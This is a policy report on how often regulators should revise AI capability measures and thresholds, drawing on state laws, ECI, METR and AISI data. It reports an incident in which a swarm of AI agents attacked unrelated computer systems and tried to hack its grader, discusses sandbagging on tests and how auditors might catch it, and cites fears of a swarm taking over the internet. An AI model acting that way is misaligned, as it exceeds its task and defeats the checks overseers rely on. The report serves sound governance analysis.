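# Quarterly Review of AI Capability Measures by Regulators: Feasibility and Institutional Capacity

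## What a regulator would review, and the review periods now in use

Laws on advanced AI usually apply to the small group of models capable enough that they might help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer systems on a large scale or escape their developer's control. To pick out that group, legislators need a capability measure, a quantity that stands for how capable a model is, and a threshold, the value of the measure at which a requirement begins to apply. Because developers improve their models quickly, a measure that picked out the right models when a law passed may pick out the wrong ones two years later. One remedy is for a regulator to decide on a schedule whether to change the measure or the threshold. The time between these scheduled decisions is the review interval, which is three months under a quarterly review.

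Most current laws measure models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Compute is only a proxy for capability, because a developer with better methods can train an equally capable model with much less of it. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures capability more directly and lets testers compare models. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score.

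The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is such an index. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, scores 154.0, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a hypothetical law required developers to publish a risk report for any model scoring above 155, Google DeepMind would not have to publish one for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the uncertainty range extends well above the threshold.

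### Four things a review can change

A review of this hypothetical law could cover the questions in the tests, the choice of tests, the threshold, or the duties of a developer whose model crosses it. Who can reasonably make the decision differs in each case.

Test questions are the first part of a measure to need replacing. Answers leak onto the internet and from there into training data, some answer keys turn out to be wrong, and easy questions stop separating one model from another. Whoever maintains a test routinely replaces such questions and also updates the statistics that turn answers into a score. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 4, 2026 report on moving the ECI to a Bayesian statistical model. A private group can make this change on its own authority because no company's legal obligations depend on an ECI score. Under the invented law, a correction that raised Gemini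 3 Pro from 154 to 156 would bring its developer under the reporting duty even if no official had changed the threshold, so even routine maintenance would need a rule for models near the threshold.

Choosing the tests requires a judgment about which abilities matter. An index made up mostly of mathematics problems will rank models differently from one based on hacking and laboratory protocols. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes that the government start from something like the ECI, possibly with a focus on risky abilities such as automating AI research, and ideally with some private tests, which are harder for developers to game. Specialists can settle most of this, but the choice of tests affects which companies rank highest, so companies have reason to lobby over it.

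Moving the threshold changes who is subject to the law. New York did this through legislation. Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the state's RAISE Act at first had a $100 million floor on compute cost and also covered distilled models, which developers derive from larger ones at a fraction of the cost. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Leaving a threshold alone can have just as large an effect. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 Biden administration executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. There may be no natural place for such a line. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares it to a speed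 limit, which governments set even though 65 miles per hour has no deep advantage over 66.

Changing the duties is a fully political decision. California requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Illinois went further and added a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois legislature could not have used test scores to decide whether an audit was worth requiring, because that depends on how much burden people are willing to put on companies for how much protection. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, left the hardest of these questions open in the Advanced AI Framework it published in June. The company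 wants some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but it offers policymakers a range of powers and restraints to choose from, including a version in which the agency must go to court for every remedy.

These differences also affect which institution does the work. Testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, evaluate models and report their findings. They may have no power over the companies whose models they test, whereas a regulator can impose requirements and seek penalties. An institute could replace test questions every month without outside approval and could advise on the choice of tests, but only a regulator or a legislature can change a legal threshold.

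The states have so far given their offices legal duties but no means of testing models. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the Attorney General sues for penalties. New York's law places a new office inside the Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules. Neither statute assigns state officials to test models. Maldonado would fill this gap at the federal level by having Congress direct the US center to write a definition based on capabilities and a process for updating it regularly. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to evaluate models itself, alongside private evaluators or even in their place.

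### The periods now on paper

State governments have committed to reviewing their own definitions about once a year. Developers must report more often, and the three-month deadlines in the state laws apply to those reports.

The New York entries below follow the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

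| Text | What comes up for review or report | Interval | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, proposed framework | Criteria for which developers the law covers | At least once a year | A government agency |
| Anthropic, proposed framework | Risk reports | Every six months at first; more often if AI progress accelerates | The developer |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | By January 1, 2027, then yearly | The Department of Technology recommends; the Legislature decides |
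| California Legislature, SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use of models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | The developer |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | General report, with recommended updates to the law, if any | Yearly from January 1, 2028 | The new state office recommends |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts | The developer |
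| Illinois General Assembly | General report, with recommended updates to the law, if any | Yearly from January 1, 2029 | The state emergency agency recommends |
| Illinois General Assembly | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule that the agency accepts | The developer |
| All three state laws | The developer's own safety framework, including its capability thresholds | At least once a year | The developer |
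| EU AI Act, as Maldonado describes it | The threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Whenever the Commission adopts a delegated act | The European Commission |

California's review is the most definite of the state reviews. The Department of Technology must assess the three definitions against recent evidence and report to the Legislature, which alone can rewrite them. An analysis for the California Assembly described the department's role as offering guidance. The statute also lists factors the department must weigh, and two of them favor different measures. One is how far a developer can tell, before training begins, whether the law will apply to it. This favors training compute over test scores, because a company plans its compute in advance but can't test a model until it exists. Another is whether outsiders can verify the answer. A benchmark may do better on this factor, since anyone with access to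 a model can run it, while outsiders can often only estimate compute.

The New York and Illinois reviews are looser. Their agencies write a general annual report that may recommend updates to the law, but they don't have to review the compute threshold specifically. Illinois will produce its first report about two and a half years after the governor's signature.

The three-month summaries are the closest thing to a quarterly cycle in these laws. They cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, which can include unreleased ones. In their current form, the summaries would be a poor basis for a quarterly review of measures. Each developer defines capability thresholds in its own framework, so different companies' summaries may use different scales. California also lets developers replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state in writing.

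Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure, and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The annual review is a minimum, and the agency would take advice from industry, academia, government and civil society. Some documents would be tied to events instead of fixed dates. A developer would publish a system card, a public account of a model's abilities and risks, whenever it released a covered model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of four risk areas. Anthropic would itself be subject to these requirements, so at least one leading developer thinks it can meet the proposed periods.

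The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, so that standard rises as they improve and needs no review. The Act also uses a compute threshold, which has to be reviewed: a model above 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models. Maldonado notes that the Commission can amend the threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware. The Act's Code of Practice narrows systemic risk to four kinds: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

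None of these texts provides for a quarterly review of a measure or threshold, and no separate proposal for one seems to have gained attention.

### Why shorter intervals came up in 2026

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) already recommended that regulators update compute thresholds and add other metrics as the technology evolved. Sexton (2026) repeated the advice in May in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, written for the think tank Third Way, calling for definitions that are "dynamic and capability-focused". When laws mainly required transparency, an outdated measure did limited harm, since a company might publish an unnecessary report or fail to publish a necessary one. In 2026 people began to propose using the same measurements for much more consequential purposes.

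In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week later, Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published their ideas for doing this in the United States alone. They take pacing to mean control over when AI above a given capability level gets built. On that reading, a capability measure guides the policy.

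Lifland and colleagues offer four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The second bears most directly on review intervals. It would require each company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to two uses, for example 70% to running models for outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, though they assume the safety research would accidentally contribute about as much again to capabilities. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. The government would measure the capabilities of the best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly.

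In that design, a measurement directly determines what a company must do. If the index overstated progress, a company could lose research capacity needlessly, and if it understated progress, the slowdown would come late. Companies would also have a motive to make their models underperform on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think testers could catch this by fine-tuning models on AI research tasks and by having automated auditors search a company's research for training aimed at underperformance. That may be optimistic, and they describe the whole package as the product of most of a week's brainstorming. They give no timetable for the government to adjust the shares. Yearly adjustment seems too slow, though, since they estimate that pacing by the US alone could gain at most a year or so.

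Their remaining options depend less on the index. The third would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had ended some months earlier, perhaps nine. An inspector would need the date training ended but no test score, and Lifland and colleagues consider the version with an ECI cap more complicated. Under the fourth, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government would cap that risk instead of capability, for instance at a 1% existential risk per month. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, prefers to set thresholds for automated AI research in advance and push companies to move resources elsewhere only once they cross one.

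Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought similar ideas to a wider audience. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called outright for a slowdown and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access like an employee's. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress,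 and later seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first three would require developers to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit to keep the field from reaching full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people in the process), and the fifth is pacing the frontier itself. A legislature could enact the first three with today's rough thresholds, but the last two require someone to judge how fast capabilities are rising often enough to act on the findings.

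Shorter review intervals can reduce the time a faulty measure stays in use. If a measure can fail at any point in the year, a yearly review leaves the faulty version in place for six months on average and twelve at worst. A quarterly review cuts those figures to six weeks and three months, provided the regulator notices the fault and acts at once. The difference matters because the field is moving quickly. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the incident, if equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's fear about one scenario, not a measured forecast, but if it is even roughly right, an annual review could miss the whole period in which a warning would have been useful.

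However, a regulator that decides every three months may be reacting to noise. The uncertainty range on Gemini 3 Pro's score is about seven points wide, so a small change between two reviews could easily mean nothing. Companies also plan training runs well ahead, and a threshold that might move four times a year would weaken the early certainty that reviewers are supposed to aim for under California's statute. These problems would be worse if several governments kept separate review calendars, which is likely under the federal law that Amodei wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses the demand that such a law be mainly a floor, with states free to go further. Frequent changes also give officials more chances to favor or punish a particular company. Anthropic, concerned about overbroad discretion, would pair an agency's rulemaking power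 with procedural, judicial and structural safeguards. One alternative is to require only disclosure, which can work with a measure that is a year old. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

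## How often to review: how quickly a measure goes out of date

The review interval should roughly match the time a measure stays useful. Over the past six years that time has fallen from years to months, though unevenly. A regulator also has to allow for the time it takes to test models and put a decision into force.

### How long recent tests lasted

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test on subjects from genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces how scores on it have risen. When the test appeared in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, while guessing would earn 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and around then companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Leading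 models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be chance. Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them, and MMLU reached that point in about four years. If a legislature had set a threshold of 85% in 2023, the law would soon have covered every leading model, and raising the threshold would not have helped officials separate them.

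METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a benchmark that covers a much wider range of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. Testers give a model software tasks and record how long a skilled person needs for each. They then fit a curve that estimates the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

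METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so the group needed longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released on January 29, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that took at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By early March, the new set was already unable to measure Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because it solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to mark its upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. On May 8, 99 days after releasing the new set, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

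Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* still listed that as the latest update on October 6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) introduced a set with much longer tasks on November 20. For a regulator relying on this measure, the January set would have worked reasonably well for about one quarter, then been unable to measure the best models for six months.

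The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into, have gone out of date even faster. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with its safeguards off, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. Zero Energy still separates these two models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, but it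 can't show whether the next model is better than they are.

A new leading model also appears about once a quarter. Epoch AI counted 17 record scores on its capabilities index, the ECI, between December 2021 and December 2025, or about one every three months. The gaps in early 2026 were similar or shorter. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR had measured two successors, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, by April 10. An annual review would therefore have to cover several new leading models at once, while a quarterly review would usually cover one or two.

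### How fast capabilities are growing

METR measures growth by how long the leading models' horizon takes to double. In its original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the January tasks, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the November update, gives the newest figure as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

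The ECI measures growth in points instead. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record scores and found that they rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards (90% interval: 13 to 18). The change could have happened anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the three metrics on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because they can check answers automatically. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

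Growth may have sped up again since those data end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the central estimate from METR's autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which is that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads a trend of 29 points a year off METR's graph of scores for Anthropic's models, close to double Epoch AI's 15.5. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The 15.5 figure is safer for planning, and 29 is a plausible high case.

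A regulator that forecasts growth and writes a rising threshold into the rules a year ahead may still need frequent reviews, because the forecast can soon prove too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. On January 14, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a best time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours.

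### What a delay costs

How out of date a measure is depends on the review interval (T), the time from the start of testing to a decision (L), and the time from the decision until it binds developers (E). When a new measure takes effect, the evidence behind it is L + E old. The measure then stays in force for T, until its successor replaces it, so the evidence is at most T + L + E old, and T/2 + L + E old on average.

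One month is a reasonable guess for L if the test already exists. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published the results on December 1, three weeks after testing began. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model. One month for E is an assumption, and probably optimistic. The table below uses both values and gives the factor by which the best time horizon grows while the measure ages.

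| Review interval | Average age | Worst age | Growth at worst age, if horizons double every 4 months | Growth at worst age, if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 months | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months | 2.4 times | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 5 months | 8 months | 4.0 times | 4.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 months | 14 months | 11 times | 15 times |

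Each factor in the table is 2^(age / doubling time). For a quarterly review at the newest rate, this is 2^(5/3.6), or 2.6. Real models give a similar result. Fourteen months before METR's November update, the leading model was GPT-5, with a horizon of 214 minutes on the January tasks. Going from 214 minutes to a 40-hour week is an increase by a factor of 11, somewhat below the table's 15.

Going from quarterly to monthly reviews gains little, because L and E alone make up two of the remaining months. If E is six months, because a legislature has to act or the law requires long notice, cutting it to one month reduces the average age of a measure by five months, while switching from annual to quarterly reviews reduces it by only four and a half. An agency with slow legal procedures should therefore work at least as hard on speeding them up as on reviewing more often.

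If testers need five months to build a replacement test, as AISI did to build Zero Energy, the best time horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 while they work, so a test aimed at today's best models will be too easy when it opens. In April, Lee thought that adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours and beyond could keep METR's benchmark useful for at least a couple more years. At the current pace, the best time horizon would go from 40 hours to 160 in about seven months. Timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers have weeks to spare for it. A quarterly review can only choose among tests that already exist, so testers have to build new ones continuously and well ahead of the reviews.

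These factors describe growth in the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They don't measure how long a model can work unattended, and a doubled horizon does not make a model twice as dangerous or useful. Even on METR's own tasks, a doubling does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of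 improvement.

Whether these horizons carry over to real work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), by Epoch AI's own staff, similarly found that the two models with the highest ECI scores both fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

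If horizons on real work double every seven months, as they did at the old rate, the worst-case factors fall to 1.6 for a quarterly review and 4 for an annual one. That weakens the case for quarterly reviews of rules about job losses, for example. The slower rate matters less for hacking, because the cyber ranges measure something close to a real attack, and models went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in about eight months. The ages in the table don't depend on any choice of scale, so a regulator can more safely tell a legislature that its measure is five months old than that models have become 2.6 times as capable.

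If ECI scores rise by 15.5 points a year, the same delays leave a quarterly measure at most 6 points behind and an annual one at most 18. At 29 points a year, the maximum gaps are 12 and 34 points. An 18-point gap is larger than the one between OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025.

### Whether a quarter is long enough to see a change

Three months may instead be too short to measure progress. At Epoch AI's later rate, the best score should rise 3.9 points in a quarter, just over half the 6.9-point uncertainty range on Gemini 3 Pro's score. GPT-5.2's range is wider, at 8.0 points (149.0 to 157.0).

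Treating such a range as a 90% interval with normally distributed errors gives each score a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.9 points. To be 95% sure that the newer model is better, a regulator would need to see a gap of at least 4.8 points. If the true rise over one quarter is 3.9 points, it will see a gap that large only about 37% of the time. After two quarters, the chance is about 84%. If the ECI is now rising 29 points a year, the chance after one quarter is about 79%. These figures are rough and may be somewhat pessimistic, because two models that take the same tests probably share some of their errors.

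Record scores also rise in steps. The release dates and scores in Epoch AI's data give this picture for 2025:

| End of | Best model so far | ECI | Rise over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.28 | |
| March 2025 | o1 | 142.28 | 0 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.75 | 6.47 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 1.25 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 3.99 |

A regulator that looked only at the latest quarter would have wrongly concluded in March that progress had stopped and in June that it was running at 26 points a year. Companies were training new models in the first quarter and happened to release several in the second.

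Changes to the test can look like progress too. When METR switched to its January tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 without any change in the model. At the newest doubling time, real progress would take more than two months to produce the same rise. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and noted that, as the tasks saturated, the results were becoming more sensitive to such choices.

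Trends are more robust than single scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well.

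A quarterly review should therefore estimate growth from a longer run of data, perhaps the last two years, updated with the newest quarter. Many review questions don't require a growth estimate. Officials could see within days that two models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, or that the interval for Opus 4.6 stretched from 5 to 66 hours. Three months is long enough to find a broken test, but usually too short to justify moving a threshold by a few points. If a regulator moved it anyway, noise alone could cause the same model to fall in and out of the rules.

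### Fixed dates, triggers or both

A regulator could review a measure on fixed dates, whenever a specified event occurs, or both. Fixed dates work best for a measure that gradually becomes less useful. For example, no single event marked the end of MMLU's usefulness, but a scheduled check would have shown the scores bunching together well before companies dropped the test. Fixed dates also let testers plan their work, and nobody has to justify opening a review that a company would rather avoid.

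The disadvantage of quarterly review is the delay before regulators consider new evidence. Suppose reviews begin on the first day of January, April, July and October. A regulator that noticed the wide interval for Opus 4.6 on March 5 would have waited 27 days for the next review. The delay would have been 54 days for METR's warning of May 8, and would be 31 days for the Zero Energy results of December 1. AISI reported the completion of The Last Ones in April, too late for that month's review, so the delay would have been two to three months.

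Model releases are the most obvious trigger for a review, but they are frequent. If every new ECI record in 2025 had triggered one, six reviews would have begun that year, with none in the first quarter and two within a week in April. Because each review needs two months for testing and legal steps, several would have overlapped. METR already skips some releases because it lacks capacity, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it has not measured.

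Developers also decide when to release a model, and may use it internally for months before that. Some models in METR's graph of Anthropic's progress appear only under labels such as "Model 2". A release trigger would work best if there were only a few developers, releases were large and infrequent, and reviewers had access to models before launch, as AISI did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Saturation is a better trigger for finding faulty tests, provided the regulator defines it in advance. For example, the regulator might open a review when the upper end of the best model's interval exceeds three times the estimate. On METR's January tasks, the upper end for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, so no review would have opened. For Opus 4.6 it was about 5.5 times, and the review would have begun by early March, two months before METR posted its warning. This trigger doesn't work for training compute,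 which has no maximum score. A compute threshold can become a poor guide to capability without any visible sign in the measure.

Incidents can expose dangers that no test covers. The swarm attack that Amodei cited in September is an example. An incident trigger makes most sense for rare and serious failures. It would work poorly as the main schedule, because the regulator would learn that its measure was wrong only after something had gone wrong and someone had reported it.

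A mix of scheduled and early reviews best suits current conditions, in which capabilities grow steadily but sometimes jump, and a test may stop being useful within weeks. The regulator would keep its quarterly reviews, and would review a measure early if its test became saturated or a serious incident affected it. Data from an ordinary model release would wait for the next scheduled review. Under this rule, the regulator might have opened early reviews in 2026 of the time horizon in March, the first cyber range in April and Zero Energy in December. With the four quarterly reviews, that would make seven for the year, three of them limited to a single measure.

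If the regulator notices a trigger within two weeks, and testing and legal steps take two months as before, it can replace a faulty measure two and a half months after the fault appears. For slower changes that set off no trigger, the worst case under the quarterly schedule is still five months. A regulator with reliable triggers could space its fixed dates six months apart to save staff time, but the worst case for slower changes would then rise to eight months. That is hard to justify while horizons double every 3.6 months, though it might be acceptable if growth returned to its earlier pace.

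## Choosing measures that can be revised and still compared

Replacing a test that is no longer useful helps only if the regulator knows how scores on the new test relate to scores on the old one. Otherwise a threshold written for the old test can't be applied to the new one, and nobody can tell whether models improved between two reviews. The four main candidates for a measure are training compute, pretraining loss, a single benchmark and a capability index. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after only the first stage of its training.

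| Measure | What it captures | How a developer could game it | What happens at a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the training effort, whatever the developer got out of it | Train more efficiently, or derive a small model from a large one | Old and new figures stay comparable, but their relation to capability shifts |
| Pretraining loss | Skill at predicting text before later training | Worsen the loss on the test text, or move effort to later training | Developers must run their old models on the new text |
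| Single benchmark | One skill, over a limited range of difficulty | Train on similar questions, or fail some on purpose | A new test starts a new scale |
| Capability index | Average ability over many benchmarks | The same as for one benchmark, but on many tests at once | Scores stay comparable if enough models take both old and new tests |

### Training compute and single benchmarks

Compute figures from different years need no conversion, because an arithmetic operation doesn't change. However, the capability that developers can get from a given number of operations does change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to 6.4 × 10^25 after one quarter and 1.7 × 10^25 after a year to keep covering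 equally capable models. But the estimate rests on three families of Llama models, and the range across them runs from no reduction to fiftyfold a year, so the right correction for one quarter could be anything from none to a cut of more than 60%.

The states' figure may already be too high. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If California counts operations the same way, those models fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were writing rules around the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other methods, such as having models reason at length before they answer.

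A single benchmark measures ability directly, but only part of it. Ho and colleagues tested how well various measures predicted METR's time horizons, using R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. Their index scored 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scored 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, had a negative R², meaning that guessing the average would have worked better. FrontierMath scored highest, at 0.97, but that result covers only about ten models, which is too few to rely on.

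Choosing a single benchmark would also favor some companies over others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than predicted from its overall ability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A threshold on SWE-bench Verified would therefore tend to apply to Anthropic's models first, and one on GeoBench to Google's.

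### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. To measure loss, a developer takes text the model has never seen, looks up the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token, and averages −ln p over all the tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

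*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. It gives OpenAI's own figures for 13 models, which is information developers almost never publish. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

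Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks that nobody may be testing for them today. This is the best argument for loss as a measure, because a regulator can use it without guessing which abilities to examine. Loss is also available before a developer has spent months turning the raw model into a product. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, so a regulator reviewing quarterly would have one or two chances to act. The trend may be less reliable than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact,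 though Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right.

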